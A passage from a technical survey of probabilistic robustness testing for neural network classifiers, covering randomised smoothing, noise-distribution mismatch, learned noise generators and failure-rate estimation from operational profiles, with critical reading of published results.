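Dividing the input region works well with five inputs but becomes impractical with thousands, because the number of boxes grows too fast. Splitting ReLU units is less sensitive to the number of inputs but depends more on the size of the network. On CIFAR-10 networks with 32 channels, BaB-prob settled 97% of cases with two hidden layers and 33% with four.

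Plain Monte Carlo would be hard to beat on this task. Ninety draws without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%, and they take a fraction of a second even on a large image classifier. An analytical method should have the advantage of giving a result with no statistical error. But Wang and Tsiotras found exact probabilities too slow to compute in many dimensions, so they also used Monte Carlo, sampling simple linear conditions instead of the network. Their results are therefore statistical too, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

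In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also divide the input region into boxes, but choose the boxes more carefully. They sample inputs, keep mainly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fit a regression tree, which divides the region into boxes that follow this boundary. CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, then checks each box. The total probability of the boxes that CROWN proves safe is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the boxes it proves unsafe is an upper bound. The samples affect only how the region is divided, so the bounds remain valid even when an unlucky sample makes them wider.

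On one ACAS Xu network, this method showed in 47 seconds that the probability of safe behaviour was between 98.5% and 100%. A basic version that always halves the longest side of a box had not finished after two hours. This is consistent with PV's success on ACAS Xu in the table above, because deciding whether a probability exceeds 95% is easier than finding a narrow range for it. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the range was still 8 to 65 percentage points wide.

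Sampling could match these results in far less time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 45,000 draws give a range as narrow as the one for the ACAS Xu network at 99% confidence, and about 25 draws match the widest range for the rocket controller. The analytical bounds carry no risk of sampling error, which may matter to a regulator, but they are currently practical only for small networks or low-dimensional inputs.

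Analysis is more promising than sampling for very small probabilities. For the linear classifier with 3,072 pixels, PROVEN's formula bounds the violation probability at 7 × 10⁻⁸ without sampling, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 70 million samples to reach the same bound. But the formula assumes independent noise, so the bound does not apply if all the pixels brighten together.

### Randomised smoothing

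Randomised smoothing uses sampling to certify the worst-case robustness of a new classifier built from the original network f, not of f itself. To classify an input, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that f gives the same answer on a share p of all noisy copies of an input, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then keeps this answer for every input within an L2 distance of

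R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the input by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. In the worst case, the share of copies with the original answer falls from p to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ ), which reaches one half when t equals R. No attacker can do better, whatever the network computes.

The tester estimates p by sampling and calculates the certified radius from a lower confidence bound on p. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is 3.8σ, so using a thousand times as many copies multiplies the radius by only about 2.5.

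The method avoids the problem of unrepresentative noise because the system itself adds the noise during use. The tester draws from the same distribution, so there is no need to guess which disturbances will occur in practice. Subject to the small error level, the certificate covers any real disturbance within the radius, whether random or deliberate.

This protection has several drawbacks. The system must run the network many times for each answer, and certification is slow enough that researchers typically test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images, as Mangal and colleagues note. The original network may still have adversarial examples very close to the input, so the certificate does not apply if someone deploys that network without the smoothing. The certified L2 radius can also correspond to a small L-infinity radius. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 agreeing copies, the L2 radius is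 0.95, but for an image of 150,528 numbers this guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.6/255.

### Whether to assume a distribution

In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) object to methods that assume a distribution over inputs. They argue that safety-critical applications typically require a worst-case analysis and that adversarial examples often occupy a negligibly small part of the input space.

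Cardelli and colleagues combine sampling with formal verification to study Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. They draw sets of weights from this distribution, run a verifier on each resulting network and estimate how often a network drawn this way has an adversarial example. The model defines this distribution, so, as with randomised smoothing, they need no assumption about how often each disturbance occurs.

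In response to demands for worst-case proofs, Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can tolerate some risk. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training is unlikely to make such a network perfectly robust, so a verifier that succeeds will usually show only that a failing input exists. A manufacturer deciding whether to release the car, or which of two networks to use, needs to know how common failures are. If the network is too large for a verifier, sampling may be the only way to learn anything about the ball as a whole.

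When disturbances arise by chance, this reply answers the objection about rarity but not the one about the assumed distribution. A manufacturer needs to know whether the risk in real use is acceptable, and that risk may differ from the risk under the assumed distribution.

Verification works best on small networks with a precise specification. Each ACAS Xu property covers a range of positions, speeds and directions, not a ball around one example. A proof holds for every situation in that range, however rare, and the tester needs neither a noise model nor a set of example inputs to centre balls on. For image classifiers, nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a stop sign, so verifiers have to check balls around chosen images instead.

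### What a proof over a ball settles

If a network is proven to give the right answer everywhere in a ball, the violation probability is zero for every perturbation distribution inside that ball. This includes independent noise, brightness shifts and deliberate attacks, as long as they stay within the radius. The proof does not determine which balls to check or how many real inputs lie in them.

Suppose that the verifier certifies a share c of the centres that occur in real use, each with its correct class, and that a share u of the disturbed inputs around those centres falls outside their balls. If the disturbances do not change the true class, the failure rate λ in use satisfies

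λ ≤ 1 − c · (1 − u)

If c = 80% and u = 5%, the network fails on at most 24% of real inputs. The bound doesn't depend on how perturbations are distributed inside the ball, but c and u both depend on how the network is used in practice.

Mangal and colleagues prove this result for disturbances that stay within the ball. If inputs of different classes are far enough apart, accuracy under any such disturbance is at least c. A tester can estimate c by certifying a sample of labelled images. With 1,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points at 99% confidence, but only if the images are a random sample of the centres in real use.

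Le and Cao show how much the choice of images can matter. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds to recognise frost in pictures of Mars, and certified each on two sets of 50 images. The correlation between the networks' results on the two sets was as low as 0.31, so the most robust network on one set was often not the most robust on the other. Some of this is probably chance, since each set had only 50 images. For handwritten digits, the correlation was at least 0.97.

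A system can avoid choosing centres in advance by running a verifier on every input it receives and withholding its answer if the proof fails. Mangal and colleagues point out that a successful proof guarantees the same answer on the received input and the undisturbed original if the two are within the radius of each other, but that answer may still be wrong. The verifier must also work in real time, which rules out complete verification and randomised smoothing for most purposes. Mangal and colleagues recommend training networks so that a simple limit on how fast their outputs can change is enough to prove robustness.

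Choosing the radius means trading c off against u. A larger ball contains more of the real disturbances, but fewer balls can be certified. In Le and Cao's experiments with digits, the average certified share fell from 82% at a radius of 0.006 to 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008. At 0.007, the share had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the ten networks, although all of them had nearly the same accuracy. A proof for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another from the same training procedure.

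The norm determines which disturbances count as small. Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls as a minimum requirement, arguing that nobody can formally define when two images look alike to a person. Rotated images do not form a norm ball, but a verifier can treat the angle as the input and prove that the answer stays the same over a range of angles. A proof for rotation alone does not cover a rotated image with added camera noise, so the verifier would have to consider both changes together.

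## Experiments that change the perturbation distribution

The bounds for mismatched distributions account for the worst possible network. Trained networks may be less sensitive to the choice of noise, and researchers can test this by changing the noise while keeping the network fixed.

### Training with one kind of noise and testing with another

Wang, Webb and Rainforth report that robustness to random noise carries over from one perturbation distribution to another, and conclude that engineers need not know exactly what noise will affect a network's inputs. Their evidence comes from MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained one small network without noise, four with uniform noise of radius 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and one with Cauchy noise of scale 0.5. They then tested all six under uniform noise with radii from 0.001 to 0.7.

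Networks trained with stronger noise did better under strong test noise, often by more than a factor of ten, but were less accurate on clean images. The Cauchy-trained network achieved "decent performance" under uniform noise, a result shown only in a chart, without numerical values. This is a mild test because the network had trained on stronger noise than it was tested on. With Cauchy noise at scale 0.5, half of all changes are larger than 0.5 and about 39% are larger than 0.7, the largest change in any of the tests. Wang, Webb and Rainforth do state this condition in their advice, which is to train with noise of higher variance than the noise expected in use.

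On CIFAR-10 they changed only the strength of the noise. They rescaled the pixel values, so a radius of 0.157 corresponds to about 8/255 and 0.5 to about 25/255. The table gives accuracy on all test images:

| Trained with | No noise | Uniform, 0.157 | Uniform, 0.5 | Attack, 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise, 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
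| Uniform noise, 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Attacks, 0.157 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

The network trained on weak noise has an error rate of 7.6% under weak noise and 24% under strong noise. The network trained on strong noise has an error rate between 10% and 12% under both, which is about four percentage points worse than the first network under weak noise. An engineer who knows only roughly how strong the noise will be might accept that increase.

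*PRBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, tests different kinds of noise more fully. It covers 229 models trained on seven datasets and estimates robustness from 100 noisy copies of each image that the model classified correctly without noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it paired three kinds of training noise with three kinds of test noise. A network trained on uniform noise kept the right answer on 99.1% of copies with uniform noise of radius 0.03, and on 98.7% with either Gaussian or Laplace noise. At radius 0.12, the figures fell to 70.5% for uniform noise, 49.3% for Gaussian and 48.1% for Laplace. A network trained on Gaussian noise did better at that radius on all three, including uniform noise, with 85.3%, 70.5% and 69.4%.

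Most of these differences seem to come from the strength of the noise and not from its shape. The scores under uniform noise of radius 0.1 almost match those under the other two kinds at radius 0.08:

| Training | Uniform, 0.1 | Gaussian, 0.08 | Laplace, 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61.7% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| Uniform noise | 82.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Attacks | 96.6% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

This would make sense if the benchmark draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the radius and moves larger changes back to the edge of the ball. Each number would then have a standard deviation of 0.058 in both the uniform and the Gaussian column. The sum of thousands of independent changes is nearly normal, and its width depends only on their variances. The shape of the noise in each pixel therefore hardly matters for a score that is roughly linear in the ball.

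The same reasoning does not hold when pixels change together. The linear classifier from the earlier sections has a failure probability of about 10⁻²³ under independent uniform noise of radius 8/255. If all the pixels in each 4×4 block of a colour channel instead shift by the same random amount, the probability rises to about 0.6%, even though each pixel's own distribution is unchanged. Wang, Webb and Rainforth did not test this kind of noise, and the *PRBench* comparison of noise types did not include it.

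### Learning a damaging distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the lowest robustness over a set of admitted distributions "non-parametric probabilistic robustness". To estimate it, they train a noise generator against a fixed classifier:

1. A small auxiliary network reads the features that an image classifier computes from an image, and in some versions also the true class. It outputs the weights, means and covariances of K Gaussian distributions over short lists of numbers, typically 128 long.
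2. The generator picks one of the K distributions according to the weights and draws a list from it.
3. A linear map and bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging pictures smoothly, turn the list into a perturbation the size of the image. The function r · tanh keeps every change below the radius r.
4. The classifier processes the altered image. Gradient descent then adjusts the generator to reduce the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong class.

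Choosing one of K distributions is a discrete step without a gradient, so during training the generator blends them with random weights that gradually approach a single choice. After 50 passes through the training images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues freeze the generator, draw noise for the test images and count the errors, as in plain Monte Carlo. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 16/255 and seven Gaussian distributions, they found:

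| Noise or attack | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Laplace noise | 95.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.3% |
| Three-step gradient attack | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0% |

The learned noise raised the failure rate from 2.8% to 23.7%. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, it caused between 2.6 and 10.5 times as many failures as uniform noise. A tester who measured only uniform noise would therefore have greatly underestimated the failure rate under the learned noise, even though both are random and lie in the same ball.

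Unlike uniform noise, the generator's noise can be centred away from the original image, so it can push many images in a harmful direction on average. When the noise did not depend on the image, Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed that much of the probability lay away from the centre.

### Whether the estimate is conservative

Wang, Zhang and colleagues intend their measure to answer the question "how robust can the model be at least?" when the noise is unknown. They prove the following order:

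worst-case robustness ≤ lowest robustness over the admitted distributions ≤ robustness under any one admitted distribution

The right-hand inequality holds because the lowest value in a set is no higher than any value in it. For the left-hand one, if robustness around an image is below 100% under some distribution inside the ball, the ball contains a failing input. The image then counts as zero for worst-case robustness.

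The theorem concerns the true minimum, while the 76.3% is only the value that one search reached, so the true minimum may be lower.

A second theorem in the same paper makes it possible to check the search. If the noise may depend on the image, the minimum can only fall or stay the same, because such noise can always ignore the image. Noise that may depend on both the image and its class should therefore give the lowest value of all. The reported values at radius 16/255 with seven Gaussian distributions are in a different order:

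| Noise may depend on | With smooth enlargement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Image | 84.2% | 69.0% |
| Class | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| Image and class | 76.3% | 51.8% |

A generator of image-dependent noise could ignore the image and produce the same noise as the generator with no input, which gave 73.3%. The true minimum for image-dependent noise is therefore at most 73.3%, so the reported 84.2% is at least 10.9 points too high. The headline figure of 76.3% has the same problem, because a generator that receives both image and class could reproduce the class-dependent noise, which gave 64.9%. Ten runs of the headline setting had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, so chance cannot explain gaps of this size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative estimates, but their figures for image-dependent noise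 contradict this.

Without the smooth enlargement, robustness fell as low as 36.9%. The noise found this way lies in the same ball, so a safety case that relied on "at least 76.3%" would be wrong by 39 points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left this version out of their main results because training took a lot of computation, was unstable and would hardly work for large images, which are good reasons to prefer the other version in practice.

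Two further experiments indicate that measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the generator searches. On a small set of CIFAR-10 images, robustness under a single learned Gaussian fell from 50% after 100 training passes to 34% after 500. With three Gaussians, it fell from 39% to 25%, and the loss was still decreasing. The source of the image features also mattered, as ResNet-50 scored 86.8% when the generator used ResNet-50's own features but 80.1% when it used ResNet-18's. The higher score made ResNet-50 look like the most robust of the four CIFAR-10 networks, but it partly reflects a weaker search.

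The convergence proof leaves this gap open because it shows only that gradient descent approaches a point where small adjustments to the generator no longer help much. There may be far better settings elsewhere. An appendix states that a limited number of Gaussians gives a less conservative result than the ideal measure, and bounds the difference by a total variation distance. That bound is uninformative if the admitted set includes distributions that put all their probability on one input, because their distance from any ordinary Gaussian mixture is 1, the maximum.

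The learned noise is still useful as a stress test. Once the generator is fixed, its output is an ordinary perturbation distribution, so the binomial bounds apply to it. Evaluating ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set took four seconds with the learned noise and 2.6 seconds with uniform noise. Training the generator took about an hour on one graphics card.

### Which distributions to admit

Allowing every distribution in the ball gives worst-case robustness, which is 0% for this network. Excluding distributions that put all their probability on one input makes little difference, because almost all samples from a very narrow Gaussian centred in a failing region fall in that region. An unrestricted mixture of Gaussians would therefore also give a result near 0%. The values between 37% and 84% come from the generator's design and the amount of training, not from any explicit assumption about real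 noise.

A useful lower bound would need limits on the distribution that an engineer can defend for the application, such as a minimum spread or a maximum correlation between pixels. Another limit is that the noise must not depend on the image, because vibration or a change in temperature affects a camera regardless of what it is photographing. Even with this limit, if single patterns count as distributions, the worst choice is one fixed pattern added to every image, known as a universal adversarial perturbation. Dirt on a lens is also a fixed pattern, but it isn't chosen to cause the most errors.

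Wang, Webb and Rainforth show that training on strong noise can protect a network against weaker noise of another shape. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that a normally trained network can have very different failure rates under two distributions in the same ball. These findings are compatible because they concern different families of noise and different uses of it. For independent pixel noise, a tester mainly needs to know the noise's strength, but that is not enough if pixels can change together or the noise favours a direction. Testing a noise-trained network under learned noise would show whether noise training also protects against such disturbances, but neither group reports doing this.

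### Rotation, colour and text

Many real disturbances, such as rotation and colour shifts, alter an image through a function with a few parameters rather than by adding noise to each pixel. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend call these functional perturbations. To test rotation, the tester draws an angle at random, turns the image and runs the network on it. The researchers' method, PRoA, bounds the violation probability for this process with the sequential test described earlier, and they compare its estimates with a standard approximate confidence interval.

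The choice of distribution matters much less when the perturbation has only one parameter, such as an angle. Suppose the tester draws angles uniformly between −30° and 30°, while real angles follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5°. Within this range, any set of angles is at most about 4.8 times as common in use as in the test, and a negligible share of real angles falls outside it. A bound of 0.1% on the error rate in the test therefore becomes about 0.48% in use. For noise on 3,072 numbers, a 1% difference in range made the corresponding factor extremely large. With one parameter, the tester can also plot the errors against the angle to see where they occur.

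This advantage shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and the bound covers only the transformations in the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under some other transformations, each at the mildest of several standard severity levels. Their normally trained ResNet-18 kept 99.7% of its CIFAR-10 accuracy after a brightness change and 97.3% after JPEG compression, but only 83.6% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and 73.7% under motion blur.

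Mild blur therefore damaged this network more than the learned noise did. The same was true for seven of the 12 normally trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, ResNet-18 kept 53.2% under learned noise and 33.8% under blur. Blur can change sharp edges by more than the radius, which puts the image outside the ball, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. But even the exact minimum over the ball would not have covered blur, which is a common camera fault.

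*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2022) presents another method for general transformations. It uses Chernoff–Cramér bounds, which take into account how far a random transformation moves the network's output as well as whether the answer changes. Each draw can therefore provide more information, but the result still depends on the distribution the tester draws the transformations from.

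Text has no natural equivalent of uniform noise in a ball. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies text-to-image models under random changes to the prompt. These models produce a different picture on every run, so a single changed picture is not evidence of an error. The tester has to run the model many times for each altered prompt and compare the pictures with those from the original. The tester must also decide how often each kind of change occurs. A distribution of typing errors, for example, would differ between a phone and a full-sized keyboard, and would not cover people who phrase the same request in other words.

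### Adversarial training as protection against unknown noise

Adversarial training attacks the training images at every step and trains the network on the results. It does not require a model of the noise, so it might protect against unanticipated disturbances. In *PRBench*, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept the right answer on at least 91% of noisy copies under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise at every radius up to 0.12. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

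However, their measure favours adversarial training because it excludes images that the network misclassifies without noise. The adversarially trained network classified 83.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network trained on uniform noise. If errors on clean images count as failures, the adversarially trained network classifies about 83.5% of noisy copies correctly at radius 0.03 and the noise-trained network 93.3%, so adversarial training gives about two and a half times as many errors under mild noise. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network leads by 79.5% to 66.4%, but a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6% under the same uniform noise.

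This also explains why Wang, Webb and Rainforth, who count all images, found noise training better by about four points under the noise it was trained on. The results of Wang, Zhang and colleagues for ResNet-18 at radius 16/255 lead to a similar conclusion once multiplied by clean accuracy:

| Disturbance | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 72.4% |
| Uniform noise | 85.3% | 72.3% |
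| Learned noise | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| Motion blur | 64.6% | 64.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 37.3% |

Adversarial training makes accuracy depend much less on the type of perturbation, which helps when that type is unknown. But the network is less accurate to begin with, and the table shows a large gain only under attack. Even the adversarially trained network failed about 28 times as often under learned noise as under uniform noise (4.4% against 0.16% of the images it had classified correctly). The noise generator used features from a normally trained network, so a better search might find a larger difference between the two failure rates.

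Training for robustness to random noise can also weaken protection against attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples during training. Compared with standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised robustness to random noise of scale 0.2 from 77.0% to 80.6% and barely changed clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy under a gradient-based attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. In the same experiments, a network trained on single-step attacks was 88.9% robust to random noise of scale 0.1 but only 0.01% accurate under the stronger attack.

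## Estimating failure rates from operational data

A network's failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of input occurs and how well the network handles it. Software engineers describe these frequencies in an operational profile, an idea John Musa set out in an influential 1993 article. The tester lists everything users can ask a program to do, estimates how often they will ask for each, and tests in the same proportions. The fraction of tests that fail is then an estimate of the fraction of uses that will fail.

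An image classifier has only one operation, and what varies is the picture. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the profile as a probability density over all possible inputs. They call the resulting failure rate the probability of misclassification per input, by analogy with the probability of failure on demand that engineers use for shutdown systems. If the input space consists of separate cells, with a share qᵢ of real inputs in cell i and a violation probability vᵢ there, the failure rate is

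λ = Σ qᵢ · vᵢ

Suppose that a delivery robot reads street signs, and that each cell is a weather condition (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Violation probability | Share of inputs, town A | Share of inputs, town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.01% | 95% | 60% |
| Rain | 0.5% | 4.9% | 25% |
| Low sun | 8% | 0.1% | 15% |
| **Failure rate** | | **0.042%** | **1.33%** |

The network and the local results are the same in both towns, but the failure rate is 32 times higher in town B, where low sun causes 90% of the failures. A tester who moves the robot from A to B needs only each condition's share in B, as long as each condition looks the same in both towns.

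### The cell-based method

Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells and estimate both quantities from data. They explain the method using a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. **Divide the input space.** Each cell must be small enough to contain only one true class. The closest two points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells.
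2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump of probability on every observed point and adds the bumps together. The height of the sum at a cell's centre, times the cell's area, gives its share q̂ᵢ. Refitting the density to resampled data shows how uncertain this share is.
3. **Estimate the violation probability in each cell.** The tester draws points uniformly from the cell and counts the errors. If the cell contains data from both classes, the tester sets its violation probability to 1.
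4. **Combine the estimates.** The estimated failure rate is the sum of q̂ᵢ · v̂ᵢ. If all the errors are independent, its variance is

Var(λ̂) = Σ [ v̂ᵢ² · Var(q̂ᵢ) + q̂ᵢ² · Var(v̂ᵢ) + Var(q̂ᵢ) · Var(v̂ᵢ) ]

5. **Calculate an upper bound.** Treating λ̂ as normally distributed, the 97.5% bound is λ̂ plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Suppose the shares in town A come from 1,000 photographs, only one of which shows low sun, and each violation probability comes from a million draws. The bound is then 0.059%, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the shares, so more draws inside the cells would barely help. The normal approximation is also poor for a condition that appears only once. An exact binomial bound on the share of low sun is 0.56%, which by itself would raise the failure rate to 0.079%.

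### Results on points and images

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of points and two sets of images. The table compares the error on held-out test data with the average violation probability over the tested cells, first with equal weights and then with weights from the profile:

| Dataset | Test error | Equal weights | Profile weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
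| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The profile raises the estimate for the Siemens points because many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors. For MNIST, it lowers the estimate by almost two-thirds.

The estimates for the points are probably too low. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample from real use. If so, the test error also estimates the failure rate, and it is 1.5 to 10 times higher than the profile-weighted figure. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the networks are robust. A more likely cause is that they take the network's most common answer in each empty cell as the true class, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors.

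The confidence bounds are also too narrow. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound is 0.4899%. The margin is small because the formula treats the errors in the 62,500 cells as independent, so they mostly cancel. But each bump in the density estimate is 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells rely on the same data and their errors have the same sign. If the fitted density were 5% too low wherever the network makes mistakes, the estimate would be too low by about 30 times the stated margin.

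For images, Zhao and colleagues first compressed each picture with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from the list. They fitted the profile to these lists, which had 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then divided the space of possible lists into cells and tested only the most frequent ones. At the speeds they report, testing the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for the 170,000 MNIST cells and 43 hours for the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells. They gave no confidence bounds for images.

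### Sampling the cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method by sampling cells at random instead of choosing the most frequent ones. They compress the dataset, fit the profile, rebuild a clean image from each compressed point and place a ball around it. They then pick k of these balls at random, estimate the violation probability in each by splitting, and average the results with weights proportional to the fitted density. This also gives a confidence bound for images.

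As described, this procedure counts frequency twice if the dataset is a random sample from real use. Suppose 90% of images are of a common kind with a violation probability of 0.1%, 10% are of a rare kind with a violation probability of 10%, and both kinds occupy equal volumes of the compressed space. Balls picked at random from the dataset already include nine common images for every rare one, so their plain average is the correct 1.09%. Weighting by density changes the ratio from 9:1 to 81:1 and lowers the result to 0.22%. The weights would be correct if the dataset covered the possible inputs evenly.

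Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced the average precision on the original images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

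In both robot studies, the estimates stabilized as the number of balls grew. This shows that the sampling error was shrinking, but not that the estimates were close to the true failure rate. Checking their accuracy would require counting the robot's errors on new missions.

### Missing data and changing use

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into five intervals gives 5³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 2,148 digits. Compression makes it easier to fit the profile, but the tester still has to measure violation probabilities on full-size images. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most frequent cells until they cover, say, 99% of the profile. If the tester counts all the other cells as failing, the estimated failure rate cannot fall below 1%. Assigning them the average failure rate of the tested cells avoids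 this, but assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the share of future inputs that will fall in empty cells, those with no observed inputs. If n₁ of n observed inputs are alone in their cells, the next input will fall in an empty cell with a probability of about n₁/n. When the cells are in pixel space, almost every photograph is alone in its cell, so nearly all future inputs will fall in empty cells. Zhao and colleagues accept that majority voting fails where the network does worse than random guessing, and propose finding these regions and paying people to label examples from them.

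Even in a cell that contains data, the true class depends on the estimated distance between classes. This estimate is the smallest distance in a sample, so new data can only reduce it. The first cells a tester chooses therefore tend to be too large. The tester can correct this by continuing to monitor the distance and dividing the space again when it changes. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the radius common in robustness research.

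Both groups assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell. They expect this to be reasonable for very similar inputs that differ only in noise, but say that a safety case would have to justify it. The experiments with correlated and learned noise in the previous section show that the choice of distribution can greatly change the failure rate.

The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 4.6 million in 43 hours, which would be enough, if the pictures were independent, to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. But if each sign stays in view for 100 pictures and the network misreads either all of them or none, the tester has only 46,000 independent trials and can show only that the rate is below one in 10,000. The tester should then count each sign, rather than each picture,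 as one demand. Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to separate demands, whose failure rates engineers measure per demand, from those that run continuously, whose failure rates they measure per hour.

Finally, the profile can drift. If low sun in town A became ten times as common, it would still appear in only 1% of pictures, but the failure rate would almost triple. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the density estimate during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes. This takes fairly little work because it needs no labels. However, the detector can find a change only after it happens, and the new inputs may fall in cells that nobody has tested.

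### Generating the inputs

A tester can also build a model that generates inputs and run the network on them. Li and colleagues used a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices, to generate handwritten characters in 50 classes. They took the program from Bayesian Program Learning, a model that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015. Experts can build their knowledge of a subject into the structure of such a program and then fit its probabilities to real examples. The program takes the class as an input, so the true label is known in advance, and it can generate as many centres as the tester wants.

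The resulting curve shows the share of generated characters whose violation probability is below each possible limit. In the experiment with 800 characters described earlier, this share was 95.0% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵. The tester still has to specify how often each class occurs in use.

These figures apply to the characters the program generates. Li and colleagues argue that such programs represent concepts in much the way people do, but they did not measure how closely the generated characters match the handwriting a system would receive. If the total variation distance between the two distributions were 0.05, the share of real characters below a given limit could differ from the share of generated ones by up to five percentage points. Showing that the distance is small is difficult, for the reasons given earlier.

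Autoencoders raise the same question. Dong and colleagues observed that their reconstructed underwater images kept the essential features of objects but blurred the background. A classifier that relies on the background might then behave differently on real images. A simple check is to compare the classifier's error rates on real images and on their reconstructions. A large difference would reveal a problem, but similar rates would not show that the autoencoder generates rare inputs correctly.

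### Testing on real inputs

The most direct method is to draw inputs at random from real use, label them and count the network's errors. The binomial bounds then apply directly to the failure rate in use, without cells, balls or a noise model, as long as the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Labelling the inputs takes the most effort. Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed by dividing the unlabelled inputs into groups and choosing some from each. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) select more of the inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, judging by other information, then correct for this choice so that the estimate stays unbiased. Dong and colleagues object that these methods ignore robustness around each input. But real inputs contain disturbances, so an unbiased estimate includes their effect without measuring it separately.

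Zhao and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original image. The new cases provide information about disturbances that the test set may lack, but not about kinds of image missing from it. If 1,000 original images are chosen at random, a kind of image that makes up 0.1% of real use has a 37% chance of being absent, however many new cases the tester generates around the others.

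Direct testing takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. Safety engineers often require that a critical function on a passenger aircraft fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years for one aircraft, or 525 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. They also considered running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, which helps only if the programs rarely fail together. They concluded that, at such low failure rates, experiments cannot show that joint failures are rare enough either.

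Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics. Suppose that a system has run for T hours without failing, and that before the test every constant failure rate seemed equally plausible. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

T / (T + t)

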